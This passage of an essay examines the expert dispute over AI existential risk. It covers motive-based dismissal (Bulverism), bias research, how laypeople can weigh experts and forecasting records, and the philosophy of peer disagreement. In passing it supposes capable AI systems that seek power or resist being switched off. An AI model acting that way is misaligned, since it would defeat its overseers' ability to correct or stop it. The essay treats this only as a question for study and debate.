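The same suspicion is equally justified for the other side. Andreessen's firm makes money if AI companies grow quickly. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he called the idea of an AI takeover ridiculous in 2023. The novelist Upton Sinclair complained that it is hard to make people understand something when their salaries depend on not understanding it. A researcher with shares, a career and friends in AI has several motives to think the danger is remote.

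But money can't explain the views of the many sceptics who have no stake in AI. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought extinction from AI very unlikely, and superforecasters don't have to work in the industry. Narayanan and Kapoor are known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, so they are unlikely to be serving AI companies' interests.

O'Donovan's team at UCL found that about the same share of researchers in academia and industry named existential risk as their greatest worry, according to Responsible AI UK. We might expect industry researchers to name it more often if companies were inventing the danger to sell products, and less often if salaries were blinding them to it. The result is only weak evidence against both accusations, because the question asked for one worry, most people in industry don't work at frontier labs, and the two pressures could cancel out.

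### Cults and origins

Andreessen is right that parts of the AI safety community are close-knit. Its members share a vocabulary, a few large donors and often a social life. Such a group can easily become too confident, because its members hear the same arguments from people they like and mistake this for independent agreement. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies race and digital justice, has examined what scholars call the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, meaning how the field decides what counts as knowledge. Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* covers her work, among other subjects. Researchers can usefully study this culture without calling anyone a cultist.

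The AI Impacts and Field surveys both found concern about AI safety among people who had hardly thought about the subject or didn't know its basic vocabulary. A cult might explain why some members put the risk at 90%, but not why so many outsiders put it at 5% or 10%.

Andreessen also calls the fear unscientific, and asks what would falsify it and how anyone would know that danger was close. These are fair questions about the argument itself, so people can answer them. Rosenberg and colleagues partly addressed them by asking both camps which events by 2030 would change their minds.

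Gebru and Torres make one argument that has nothing to do with ancestry, and many safety advocates would agree with it. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the argument as the claim that a system with undefined uses can't be built safely. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, but nobody can write a complete list of tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

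The claim about eugenics is a much weaker reason to reject the case for AI safety. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were both committed eugenicists, but correlation coefficients are still valid. An idea's origin can be a reason to look closely at the values behind it, such as whose future a movement wants to protect, but it isn't evidence of whether a capable AI system would resist being switched off.

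The charge of insanity is the weakest of the three. Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, have the concerns that Andreessen describes as "hysterical fear and paranoia".

### Why the other side looks biased

Naive realism is the main idea social psychologists use to explain why this kind of accusation feels so natural. It is the tendency to assume that one sees the world as it is and that any reasonable person would see the same. Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described it in 1995, and Daily Nous' *Lessons on Disagreement from a Psychologist of Human Error* sets out Ross's account in three steps. People believe that their own view is objective, so they expect reasonable people to agree once the facts are explained. They conclude that anyone who still disagrees is unreasonable or biased.

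This leaves people badly prepared for a lasting disagreement. Ross and Ward found that people enter political arguments confident that open-minded discussion will quickly narrow the disagreement, and that this confidence seldom lasts, according to You Are Not So Smart's *Transcript* of an interview with Ross. An advocate who has patiently explained instrumental convergence and been met with indifference is then at the third step, as is a sceptic who has patiently explained that language models only predict text.

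In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) tested how well opponents understand each other. They gave 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life members of campus groups six stories about women who chose abortion. Participants rated their sympathy for each woman and guessed how typical members of both camps would rate it. Pro-choice participants felt more sympathy, by an average of 2.0 points, but they guessed that the gap was 3.3 points, and pro-life participants guessed 3.7.

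Both camps therefore thought they were much further apart than they were. They also thought their own side was more extreme than it was. Participants believed that ideology had influenced their own views less than other people's, including those of people on their own side. In a second study, about a violent racial incident in New York, people who belonged to neither camp exaggerated the differences too. So an outsider who follows the AI dispute in the news could easily overestimate how far apart the two sides are.

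The second finding is the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. Pronin, Lin and Ross published three studies of it in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). In one survey, 24 Stanford students rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how much eight well-known biases affected them and the average American. They gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Travellers at San Francisco airport also thought they were less biased than the other travellers.

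People who are told about a bias often still don't see it in themselves. Pronin and colleagues asked 91 students to compare themselves with their fellow students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Of the 79, only 24% said their ratings had been too flattering, while 63% said they had been accurate and 13% said they had been too modest. Some of these students really were better than average, but 79 out of 91 is too many for all of them to have been better than a typical classmate.

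Another study comes closer to a dispute between experts. Pronin and colleagues gave pairs of students a made-up test of social intelligence and randomly assigned one a high score and the other a low score. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer thought the test was more valid than the low scorer did. Students in those pairs thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test more than their own (4.30 versus 3.57 on a seven-point scale). The difference is modest and the sample is small, but Pronin (2006), reviewing the research, called the tendency broad and pervasive.

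Vanity is only part of the explanation. Students in the 2002 research readily admitted to procrastination and fear of public speaking, which people notice in themselves, but people don't notice most of their own biases. A safety researcher may therefore think their own belief rests on arguments while attributing a sceptic's to a salary, and the sceptic may attribute the safety researcher's to a research grant. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross add in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that disagreement itself makes people see others as more biased. None of these experiments involved AI researchers, but it would be surprising if they were immune.

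### Bulverism

In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis gave the name Bulverism to the logical mistake of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly. Lewis named it after an invented boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father prove something about triangles and his mother answer, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anybody. The Bulverist tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons", according to a line quoted in *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (A Pilgrim in Narnia, 2017).

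Lewis illustrated the point with a bank account. Suppose a man adds up his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money, but his friends suspect wishful thinking. They have to check the sum to find out whether he is right. His wishes matter only if the sum is wrong, in which case they may explain how he made the mistake.

Anyone can find a motive for any opinion about AI. Critics can say that a lab employee who warns of disaster is marketing the product, and that one who calls AI safe is protecting the share price. They can say that a professor who worries wants a grant, and that one who doesn't is jealous that the important work has moved to companies. Since these explanations are available whichever view is true, they can't help us choose between the views, and we still have to check the arguments.

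Andreessen partly avoids the mistake. He writes that identifying the actors and impugning their motives isn't enough, and that their arguments deserve consideration on their merits. He also rightly gives his own argument, that AI isn't alive and therefore has no goals, before questioning the motives of those who fear extinction. But this short argument doesn't answer the case he is attacking, because the coffee robot needs a task and a plan but doesn't have to be alive. When he goes on to write about cults, he is therefore explaining away a view he hasn't refuted.

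### When discounting is fair

Motives are sometimes relevant. Readers can check an argument, such as Lewis's sum, without trusting the person who makes it, but much of what people say about AI is testimony. When Hubinger gives extinction more than a 10% chance, or a company describes a model that nobody outside it has seen, the listener has to rely partly on the speaker's honesty and judgement, so it matters whether the speaker has a financial interest or doesn't know the subject well.

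Discounting a speaker is fair, rather than Bulverism, if the reason for it would still hold for someone who didn't know whether the disputed conclusion was true. Philosophers call a stricter version of this test the independence principle.

Andreessen's remark that people are "paid to be doomers" is a fair objection. A safety researcher's income may depend on others taking the danger seriously, so even someone with no opinion about AI can reasonably trust the researcher's estimate a little less. The same reasoning applies to a venture capitalist's income. The charge that these researchers belong to a cult mostly fails. Andreessen thinks they sound extreme because they have whipped themselves into a frenzy, not because they know something that justifies their alarm. That conclusion assumes the danger is imaginary, since alarm about a real danger can be sensible.

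Clark's essay also passes the test only in part. The word "pretending" fails because it implies that the sceptics secretly know better. Someone who didn't know whether AI could threaten humanity would have no grounds for thinking that, since the sceptics might believe what they say. The complaint that some people are spending large sums to shape public opinion passes, because paid persuasion deserves caution whoever is right.

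Passing the test justifies trusting someone less, but usually not ignoring them. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. A researcher whose grant depends on it would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the warning should raise the listener's estimate to 60%. If the researcher had nothing to gain, and would still warn 90% of the time about a real danger but only 10% of the time otherwise, the same warning should raise the estimate to 90%.

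Now suppose that speaking out would do the researcher serious harm, so that the researcher would warn only 50% of the time if the danger were real, and 5% of the time if it weren't. A warning should then raise the estimate to 91%. The numbers are invented, but in general a warning is stronger evidence when the person giving it has a motive to keep quiet, and weaker when they have a motive to warn. Either way, it is still evidence of danger as long as people warn more often when the danger is real.

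### What the mistake costs

People who dismiss their critics lose the chance to be corrected by them. When critics objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute had reported its panel's 23% figure, the institute corrected the error instead of asking what they had against forecasting.

Bulverism also produces bad predictions. Someone who thought Amodei's warnings were only a way to sell AI had little reason to expect a call for slower development while Anthropic was preparing to go public. Readers who think Narayanan and Kapoor are complacent will be surprised that the two consider society's ability to absorb harm from AI badly neglected. People usually act on what they believe, so anyone who expects opponents to act out of greed or madness will often fail to predict what they do.

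People who dismiss their opponents as unserious, dishonest or insane can also lose allies. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks and stop trying to build an all-purpose one. Someone terrified of superintelligence could support that policy for different reasons, but is less likely to do so after being accused of eugenics. Safety advocates who regard the whole US government as deniers would overlook the officials who want to rein in AI. Many researchers expect AI to turn out well but still see a real chance of disaster, so insults aimed at optimists also hit many people who are worried. Robinson and colleagues warn that partisans who exaggerate their differences may never start the frank conversation that would reveal what they have in common.

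Ross tried a remedy in Northern Ireland, with Unionists and Nationalists. Before anyone could propose an agreement, each side had to keep trying to describe the other's position until the other side accepted the description. Participants found this hard at first, but they came to sympathize with each other more and caricature each other less. The exercise wouldn't necessarily make people agree about AI. By the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, each camp could describe the other's case well and their estimates had barely moved, though few of them could still have believed that their opponents had no reasons.

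### Some opponents really are careless

Some people in this dispute do deserve the insults. According to ABC News, Trump called himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, but no president can inspect a frontier model for dangerous behaviour. On the other side, a campaigner who says that most Americans expect AI to wipe them out hasn't read the rest of the poll. In both cases one can show the mistake first, and Lewis would then allow anyone to ask how the person came to make it.

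Showing that a whole side is careless is much harder than showing that some of its members are. Thousands of people have commented on AI risk, so anyone can collect a dozen foolish or dishonest remarks from either camp, and people will see the worst of them on social media without looking. Those remarks are very weak evidence about the best-informed people who hold the same view.

The argument over AI safety would continue even without cranks, salesmen and propagandists. The 22 people who spent two months on it in 2023 were none of these, and they still disagreed.

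## Whose judgement deserves more weight?

Most people can't settle the dispute over AI by checking the technical arguments, so they have to decide whom to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence the layperson could use: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

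Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had said that a layperson's trust in experts is blind. Goldman disagreed, because people who can't follow experts' reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one expert's are better than another's. For example, a juror who didn't see the crime can find out which of two witnesses was there and which has poor eyesight.

### Arguments, credentials and bias

Goldman takes it as a sign of greater knowledge when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, even if the listener can't check the answers. Quick, smooth replies are a less reliable sign because people can rehearse them. Counting unanswered objections doesn't help to choose between the best-informed people on each side of the AI dispute, who could describe each other's case well by the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

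Credentials help less here than in medicine. An AI researcher's degrees and papers show an ability to build and study AI systems, but no credential shows an ability to predict what happens once machines surpass people. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award and disagree about the danger. Safety specialists have read the most about it, but the colleagues who vouch for them mostly share their conclusions. Superforecasters earned their title by predicting other things. Frontier-lab staff use models that outsiders haven't seen, so they are the best source on what those models do now, but they have no such direct evidence about the future.

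Bias can greatly affect experts' conclusions. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Goldman worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, because a layperson who asks for a second opinion then gets the same bias again. For example, a research community might habitually overstate its findings to attract funding. Safety research attracts more money when people are alarmed, while AI research as a whole does better when they are confident. Superforecasters have less to gain from either alarm or confidence.

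### Why a hundred experts may count as five

The view with more experts behind it doesn't always deserve more weight. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement gives an outsider no more reason to accept the doctrine than the guru's belief alone.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, then hears that an expert believes it. If the expert had an 80% chance of believing the claim if it were true and a 40% chance if it were false, the reader's estimate should rise to 67%. It should rise further, to 97%, if four more equally good experts reach the same view independently, but stay at 67% if those four are only repeating the first expert.

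The followers don't have to be slavish for this to happen. In Goldman's analysis, a second expert's agreement multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by this ratio:

P(second agrees, if the first believes it and it is true) ÷ P(second agrees, if the first believes it and it is false)

If a colleague goes along with the first expert 40% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is one and their agreement is not evidence for the claim. Agreement is useful evidence if the colleague would probably have noticed a mistake, perhaps by running a separate experiment or looking hard for flaws in the argument before accepting it.

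Many safety specialists learned the case for AI risk from the same few writers, such as Bostrom and Russell, and depend on a small number of donors. A hundred specialists with a high P(doom) should therefore count as far fewer than a hundred independent opinions. The sceptics' opinions are not fully independent either. Many AI researchers trained in departments where speculation about the distant future was embarrassing, and superforecasters often share the assumption that the world changes slowly.

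Averaging many experts' answers improves accuracy much less when their errors are even mildly correlated. If the errors of any two experts in a group have a correlation of 0.2, the average of 100 experts is only about as accurate as the average of five independent ones. Asking 1,000 experts barely helps, because their average is still only about as accurate as that of five. The 2,778 replies to AI Impacts can therefore show fairly precisely what the respondents think, but they are much weaker evidence that the respondents are right.

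Views reached by an unusual route deserve extra weight. Hinton and Bengio spent decades building neural networks before they became alarmed, so their agreement with safety specialists is more informative than a new recruit's. Goldman also thinks a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and independent. For example, if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, a layperson would still have no reason to side with the creationists.

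### Who predicted AI progress best?

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. Few people can predict whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the astronomers were right.

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock faced a puzzle much like the one about AI. He noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and wondered what the word "expert" even meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then scored experts' predictions, and that work later led to the tournaments that identified superforecasters.

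Of the 172 questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament, 38 now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, so those forecasts can be scored in the same way. The table gives the probability each group assigned to AI results that came true.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
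| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave each result between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Realistically, the outcomes favour the experts by something like 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent, and one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, largely explains all four.

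The superforecasters' caution helped them on other questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the superforecasters were closer on the price of clean hydrogen and on the capture of carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts judging under uncertainty do not do significantly better than novices. The tournament only partly supports this. Educated members of the public scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile, so experts and superforecasters had some skill. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

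Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys that collect numerical forecasts and the reasons behind them, so that others can later check both.

Some forecasts in a survey that opened on 20 April 2026 became outdated very quickly. The survey used METR's measure of AI, which is the length of the software tasks it can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster said 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that on 8 May, with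 the survey still open, METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Todd (2026), who writes about AI and sits on the panel, made the broadest comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checking forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that people would have forecast well by assuming that what leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months.

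The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey, which Todd cites and which is now at least partly public, the median researcher expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize-type problem in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Safety specialists have made mistakes in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, described superintelligence arriving in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. Their scenario was too fast, though much closer than most forecasts.

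*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the opposite mistake. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that by December AI would succeed half the time at 24-hour software tasks. By early March, a new model was estimated to succeed half the time at tasks of around 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. The year before, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had considered reasons to expect very fast progress and found that the actual pace was only somewhat faster than the historical one. These forecasters chose to publish how their own predictions turned out, and other safety specialists may have done worse.

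Frontier-lab leaders look worse on a site that tracks individual predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one hit and four misses among the five predictions it has settled, including Amodei's claim that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025. The site counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd treats it as a small error. The site also selects the most prominent predictions, and five are too few to judge anyone by.

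### How solid are these records?

Most groups underestimated recent progress, but some forecasts were accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed forecasts for 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged them "just right" overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in another survey was a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2025. The actual best score was 40.7%. In August 2025, Todd had predicted only 32% by the end of 2026, which was still higher than most of the LEAP panel's forecasts. So the choice of forecasters can matter as much as whether they are called experts.

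Todd's comparison has its own weaknesses. Todd had already argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and chose which forecasts to check. The comparison also covers a period in which progress sped up, so anyone who habitually expects rapid change would look like a good forecaster.

People also disagree about what to score forecasters on. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's tests with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. On this view, forecasters underestimated test scores but may not have underestimated how useful AI is. Todd agrees that AI hasn't yet had large effects on employment or GDP, which is what most forecasters expected. A layperson may need some expertise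 just to decide which measure to judge forecasters by.

The superforecasters have at least responded to their mistakes. LEAP asks people to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their average rating from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice as much as the experts changed theirs. Their median forecast for when AI will reliably handle eight-hour software tasks is now 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. People who cite the superforecasters of 2022 for a cautious view of AI progress are therefore citing opinions that superforecasters have partly given up.

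### Does accuracy about progress carry over to catastrophe?

In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks was close to zero. The organisers had hoped that good short-term forecasters would agree about existential risk, but they did not. This is a rather weak test, since many of the 38 questions were about energy or weapons, and a person could do well overall while misjudging AI. Still, the result gives neither side grounds to claim that the better forecasters share its view.

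A forecaster's record on AI progress tests their judgement on only the first step of the case for AI safety, that AI will come to exceed people. The median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration gave that step a 90% chance by 2100 but put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%. If the sceptics became certain that AI would exceed people by 2100 and kept their other views the same, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise only to about 0.13%.

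The speed of progress might matter more, because it affects how much time people have to prepare. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times higher if progress to 2030 is rapid than if it is slow. But five times 0.12% is only 0.6%, and the concerned group's median was 20%, so being wrong about the pace of AI can't account for most of the gap. The two groups differ mainly over whether very capable AI would seek power and whether people could stop it, and nobody has a track record of predicting either.

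Even many similar events would give us little evidence about whose forecasts are better. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 5%, and none of them happens. That outcome is only about 2.3 times as likely under the first forecaster's estimates as under the second's. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be alive afterwards to compare the forecasts.

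Skill can also fail on unfamiliar subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million forecasting questions, which found that crowds were generally accurate across 12 subject areas but systematically biased in some highly consequential ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and that researchers need to learn how the systems' performance declines on unusual ones. We know just as little about how human forecasters' performance declines on such questions.

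Intermediate events may help show whose judgement deserves more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's experts and superforecasters expect AI to cause a smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. If it does, they give a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031. The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament can also be scored in 2030. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute plans to identify the panellists who were most accurate about AI and see what they believe about other topics. If the people who foresaw early accidents and failures of control also gave higher estimates of catastrophe, that would be better evidence than any score on a mathematics test.

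### Does study reveal the danger, or attract the worried?

Safety specialists have no track record of predicting catastrophe either, so the main reason to defer to them is that they have studied the risk most. Field found that experts who knew more about safety research were somewhat more worried. This may be because the arguments are good and learning them helps people see the danger, which would be a reason to give specialists more weight than their colleagues. But people who are already worried may also be more likely to study safety, and if that explains the pattern, the specialists' agreement only reflects who chose to study the subject.

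Selection alone could produce a very worried field. Suppose 1,000 computer scientists read the arguments, 100 of them are already worried, and reading changes nobody's mind. Half of the worried ones go into safety research, along with 1% of the other 900. The new field has 59 members, and 85% of them are worried. An outsider would see that most people who work on the problem are worried, even though studying it made none of them so.

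People who leave make the effect stronger. Someone who examines the case for concern for six months and finds it weak will probably go back to other work, and nobody will count them as a safety specialist. The same can happen among sceptics, because a person who comes to think AI is too dangerous to build may leave AI research. People who doubt that AI will amount to much also have little reason to join a frontier lab, which may partly explain lab leaders' fairly good record of predicting progress. Companies that expected rapid progress attracted people who shared that view, and it turned out to be right.

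The existing evidence doesn't fully fit either explanation. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines still gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction, so concern isn't confined to people who sought out the subject. But the sceptics of 2023 spent a median of 80 hours on it and barely changed their estimates. If studying the subject reliably revealed the danger, at least some of them should have raised their estimates a lot, though the organisers had picked them because those estimates were low.

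An experiment could separate the two explanations. A funder could take several hundred machine-learning researchers with no particular view, pay a random half of them to study the best arguments on both sides for a month, and ask everyone for estimates before, just after and a year later. If the half who studied became much more worried than the rest, and stayed worried, selection couldn't explain the difference. The experimenters would have to follow up everyone who dropped out, since the bored and unconvinced would be most likely to leave. Even a clear result would show only that the arguments persuade people, which bad arguments can also do. It would help to check whether the people who became worried could answer the strongest objections.

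A cheaper method is to follow newcomers. Fellowship programmes could ask all applicants, including those they reject, for their P(doom) when they apply and again two years later. Later agreement among the people who stay in the field is weak evidence if they were already at 20% when they applied, and considerably stronger if study raised their estimates from 2% to 20%.

### Different experts for different steps

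A layperson can trust different groups on different questions. Frontier-lab staff and outside testers with access to today's strongest models know the most about what those models can do. Recent records favour the judgement of people who expected rapid progress on how fast AI will improve over the next few years, with some allowance for delay. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that believers in imminent superintelligence include well-informed people with impressive forecasting records, so they shouldn't be dismissed as charlatans.

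Safety specialists are best placed to judge whether a capable system would seek power, because they know the most about the arguments and experiments, but their agreement should count for less until someone has measured the selection effect. Whether governments and companies would contain a failure before it spread depends on politics and institutions. Superforecasters have an established record of predicting these, but not in cases involving an opponent that might outthink everyone else.

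Combining opinions also tends to work better than choosing one. In the 2022 tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. A mixture of groups should do better still if the groups make different mistakes. If people's errors had a correlation of 0.2 within each group and none between groups, 20 people drawn equally from four groups would be worth about 11 independent opinions, while 200 people from a single group would be worth about five. In practice, the advantage would be smaller because people in different groups read some of the same news and one another's arguments.

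## How much should expert disagreement change one's own view?

Combining other people's opinions is fairly easy for someone who starts with none. It is harder for someone who has drawn a conclusion from the arguments about AI and then meets an equally capable person who drew the opposite conclusion from the same arguments. Philosophers have debated for about twenty years how far people in this position should change their minds, mostly using examples much simpler than AI.

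### A restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines that he and four friends add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split it evenly. He works out in his head that each of them owes $43, but one friend gets $45. The two have divided many bills this way. They usually agree, and when they don't, each has been right equally often. Neither is especially tired tonight, and neither has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks he should become much less sure of $43 and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

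The friend is Christensen's epistemic peer, someone as well informed and as able to judge the question as he is. Conciliationism is the view that one should move towards an epistemic peer's opinion on learning that the peer disagrees. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a strict version, the equal weight view, which gives a peer's conclusion as much weight as one's own. The philosopher Richard Feldman thinks that when two equally sensible and careful people have reviewed the same information and disagree, both should suspend judgement.

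In Christensen's example, he and a friend do the same sum and get different answers. Christensen gets $43, but having just done the calculation gives him no extra reason to trust his answer over his friend's. Beforehand, he would have said that if their answers differed, they were equally likely to be wrong, and he already knew that he would find his own calculation convincing. He compares the two friends to two equally good watches, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20. The owner of the first has no reason to trust it more just because it is theirs.

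Elga describes what happens when people favour their own judgement over that of someone equally reliable. Two friends with equally good eyesight watch a long series of horse races and write down the winners, but never learn the official results. One decides that she is 70% likely to be right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she will credit herself with about 70 correct answers and her friend with 30. She will conclude that she is a much better judge, even though her only evidence is that her friend's answers differed from her own.

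### When it is fair to blame the other person

Conciliationists allow people to discount an opponent's view only for reasons that don't depend on the reasoning in dispute, a requirement called the independence principle. Christensen may discount his friend's answer because she has had too much wine, but not on the grounds that the answer is $43 and she said $45, since she could use the same argument against him.

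If the friend announces that everyone owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, Christensen can ignore her without breaking the principle. His reason is that he has compared his answer with the total, which is a far more reliable check than mental arithmetic, and she evidently has not. An outsider could accept this reason without doing the sum, because it concerns the methods the two of them used and doesn't rely on the absurdity of her answer, which is exactly what they disagree about.

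Elga considers what happens when two friends each find the other's answer insane. One can stay confident if such disagreements have usually ended with the other admitting defeat, but if each has had to back down about half the time, finding the other's answer absurd is no reason to favour one's own. In the dispute over AI, a sceptic may find a 25% chance of catastrophe as ridiculous as a worried researcher finds 0.1%. Neither has a record of past catastrophes showing that their own sense of what is absurd is more reliable.

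Just saying that both sides are reasonable doesn't help much either. Christensen imagines two doctors who agree on all the facts about a patient but not on the diagnosis. One gives more weight to a theory's simplicity and puts the probability of diagnosis A at 65%. The other gives more weight to how well a theory fits the data and puts it at 35%. The treatment for A is excruciating. Christensen thinks the first doctor can't admit that the colleague's estimate is equally well supported and still order the treatment. The first doctor should either think the colleague has weighed something wrongly or become less sure of A.

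The sceptical and worried researchers in the 2023 study weighed theory and past experience differently. Calling both views reasonable does not settle a government decision that depends on which group is right.

### Standing firm

The steadfast view is that a person may sometimes keep an opinion unchanged when an epistemic peer disagrees. Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argued that once a person has thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments, a peer's disagreement alone is not a good reason to change their view. One of his arguments was that actual disagreement is partly an accident. The same evenly balanced arguments might happen to convince everyone of one side in one imaginary world and split opinion in another. Kelly thought that a student who knows the arguments should reach the same conclusion in both worlds, because the arguments are the same.

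Christensen answers that we always knew peers could disagree with us, because we know people make mistakes, but an actual disagreement is evidence that somebody has made one. He also points out that Kelly's reasoning would let a diner stick to $43 if 17 expert calculators all got $45, as long as $43 happened to be correct. The diner can't know that $43 is correct, and staying confident would be foolish even if it were.

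Kelly later gave up part of the steadfast view. Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* describes a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to one colleague after another. Each checks it independently and wrongly declares it unsound. Kelly now says the mathematician should become less confident, although the proof is sound, because the colleagues' verdicts are still evidence even when they are misleading.

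He still rejects the equal weight view because it gives bad reasoning as much weight as good reasoning. In one of his examples, two people study the same evidence, which supports a 20% probability for some claim. One reads it correctly and says 20%, and the other badly misjudges it and says 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, as if the evidence no longer mattered once they had judged it.

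A second example is worse for conciliationists. The evidence supports 30%, but both people misread it, one saying 70% and the other 90%. They split the difference and settle on 80%. Under the equal weight view, 80% is now a reasonable opinion, even though they reached it by averaging two mistakes. Something similar could easily happen in a safety research group or a team of forecasters.

Under Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, a reasonable opinion depends on both the original evidence and what other people made of it. How much each counts varies from case to case. One doubtful colleague should barely shake a mathematician who has a real proof, because a proof is about as strong as evidence gets. Two people at the finishing line who disagree about which horse won by a nose should both end up undecided, because each has little evidence beyond a glimpse. As more peers weigh in independently,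 their opinions count for more and can eventually outweigh the original evidence.

This seems closer to the truth than either extreme, but it is hard to apply. In Kelly's first example, the person who said 20% should move less than the person who said 80%. But each thinks they read the evidence correctly, so each will conclude that they should move less. Kelly accepts that nobody can view their own reasoning from a God's-eye point of view. Still, his view gives people a reason to recheck the argument, which someone who only averages opinions might not bother to do.

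On AI risk, the total evidence view gives fairly similar advice to conciliationism. The original evidence consists of theoretical arguments, analogies, and experiments on systems much weaker than the ones people fear, and none of it is close to a proof. The less decisive the evidence, the more it should matter that capable people interpret it differently. However, Kelly stresses that opinions count for less when people have copied them from one another, as many on both sides of this dispute have.

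### A rule that argues against itself

Philosophers disagree about conciliationism. Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, so it applies to disagreements about itself. By its own rule, a conciliationist who is 90% confident in the view and meets an equally good philosopher who gives it 10% should drop to 50%, and so become unsure whether to follow it.

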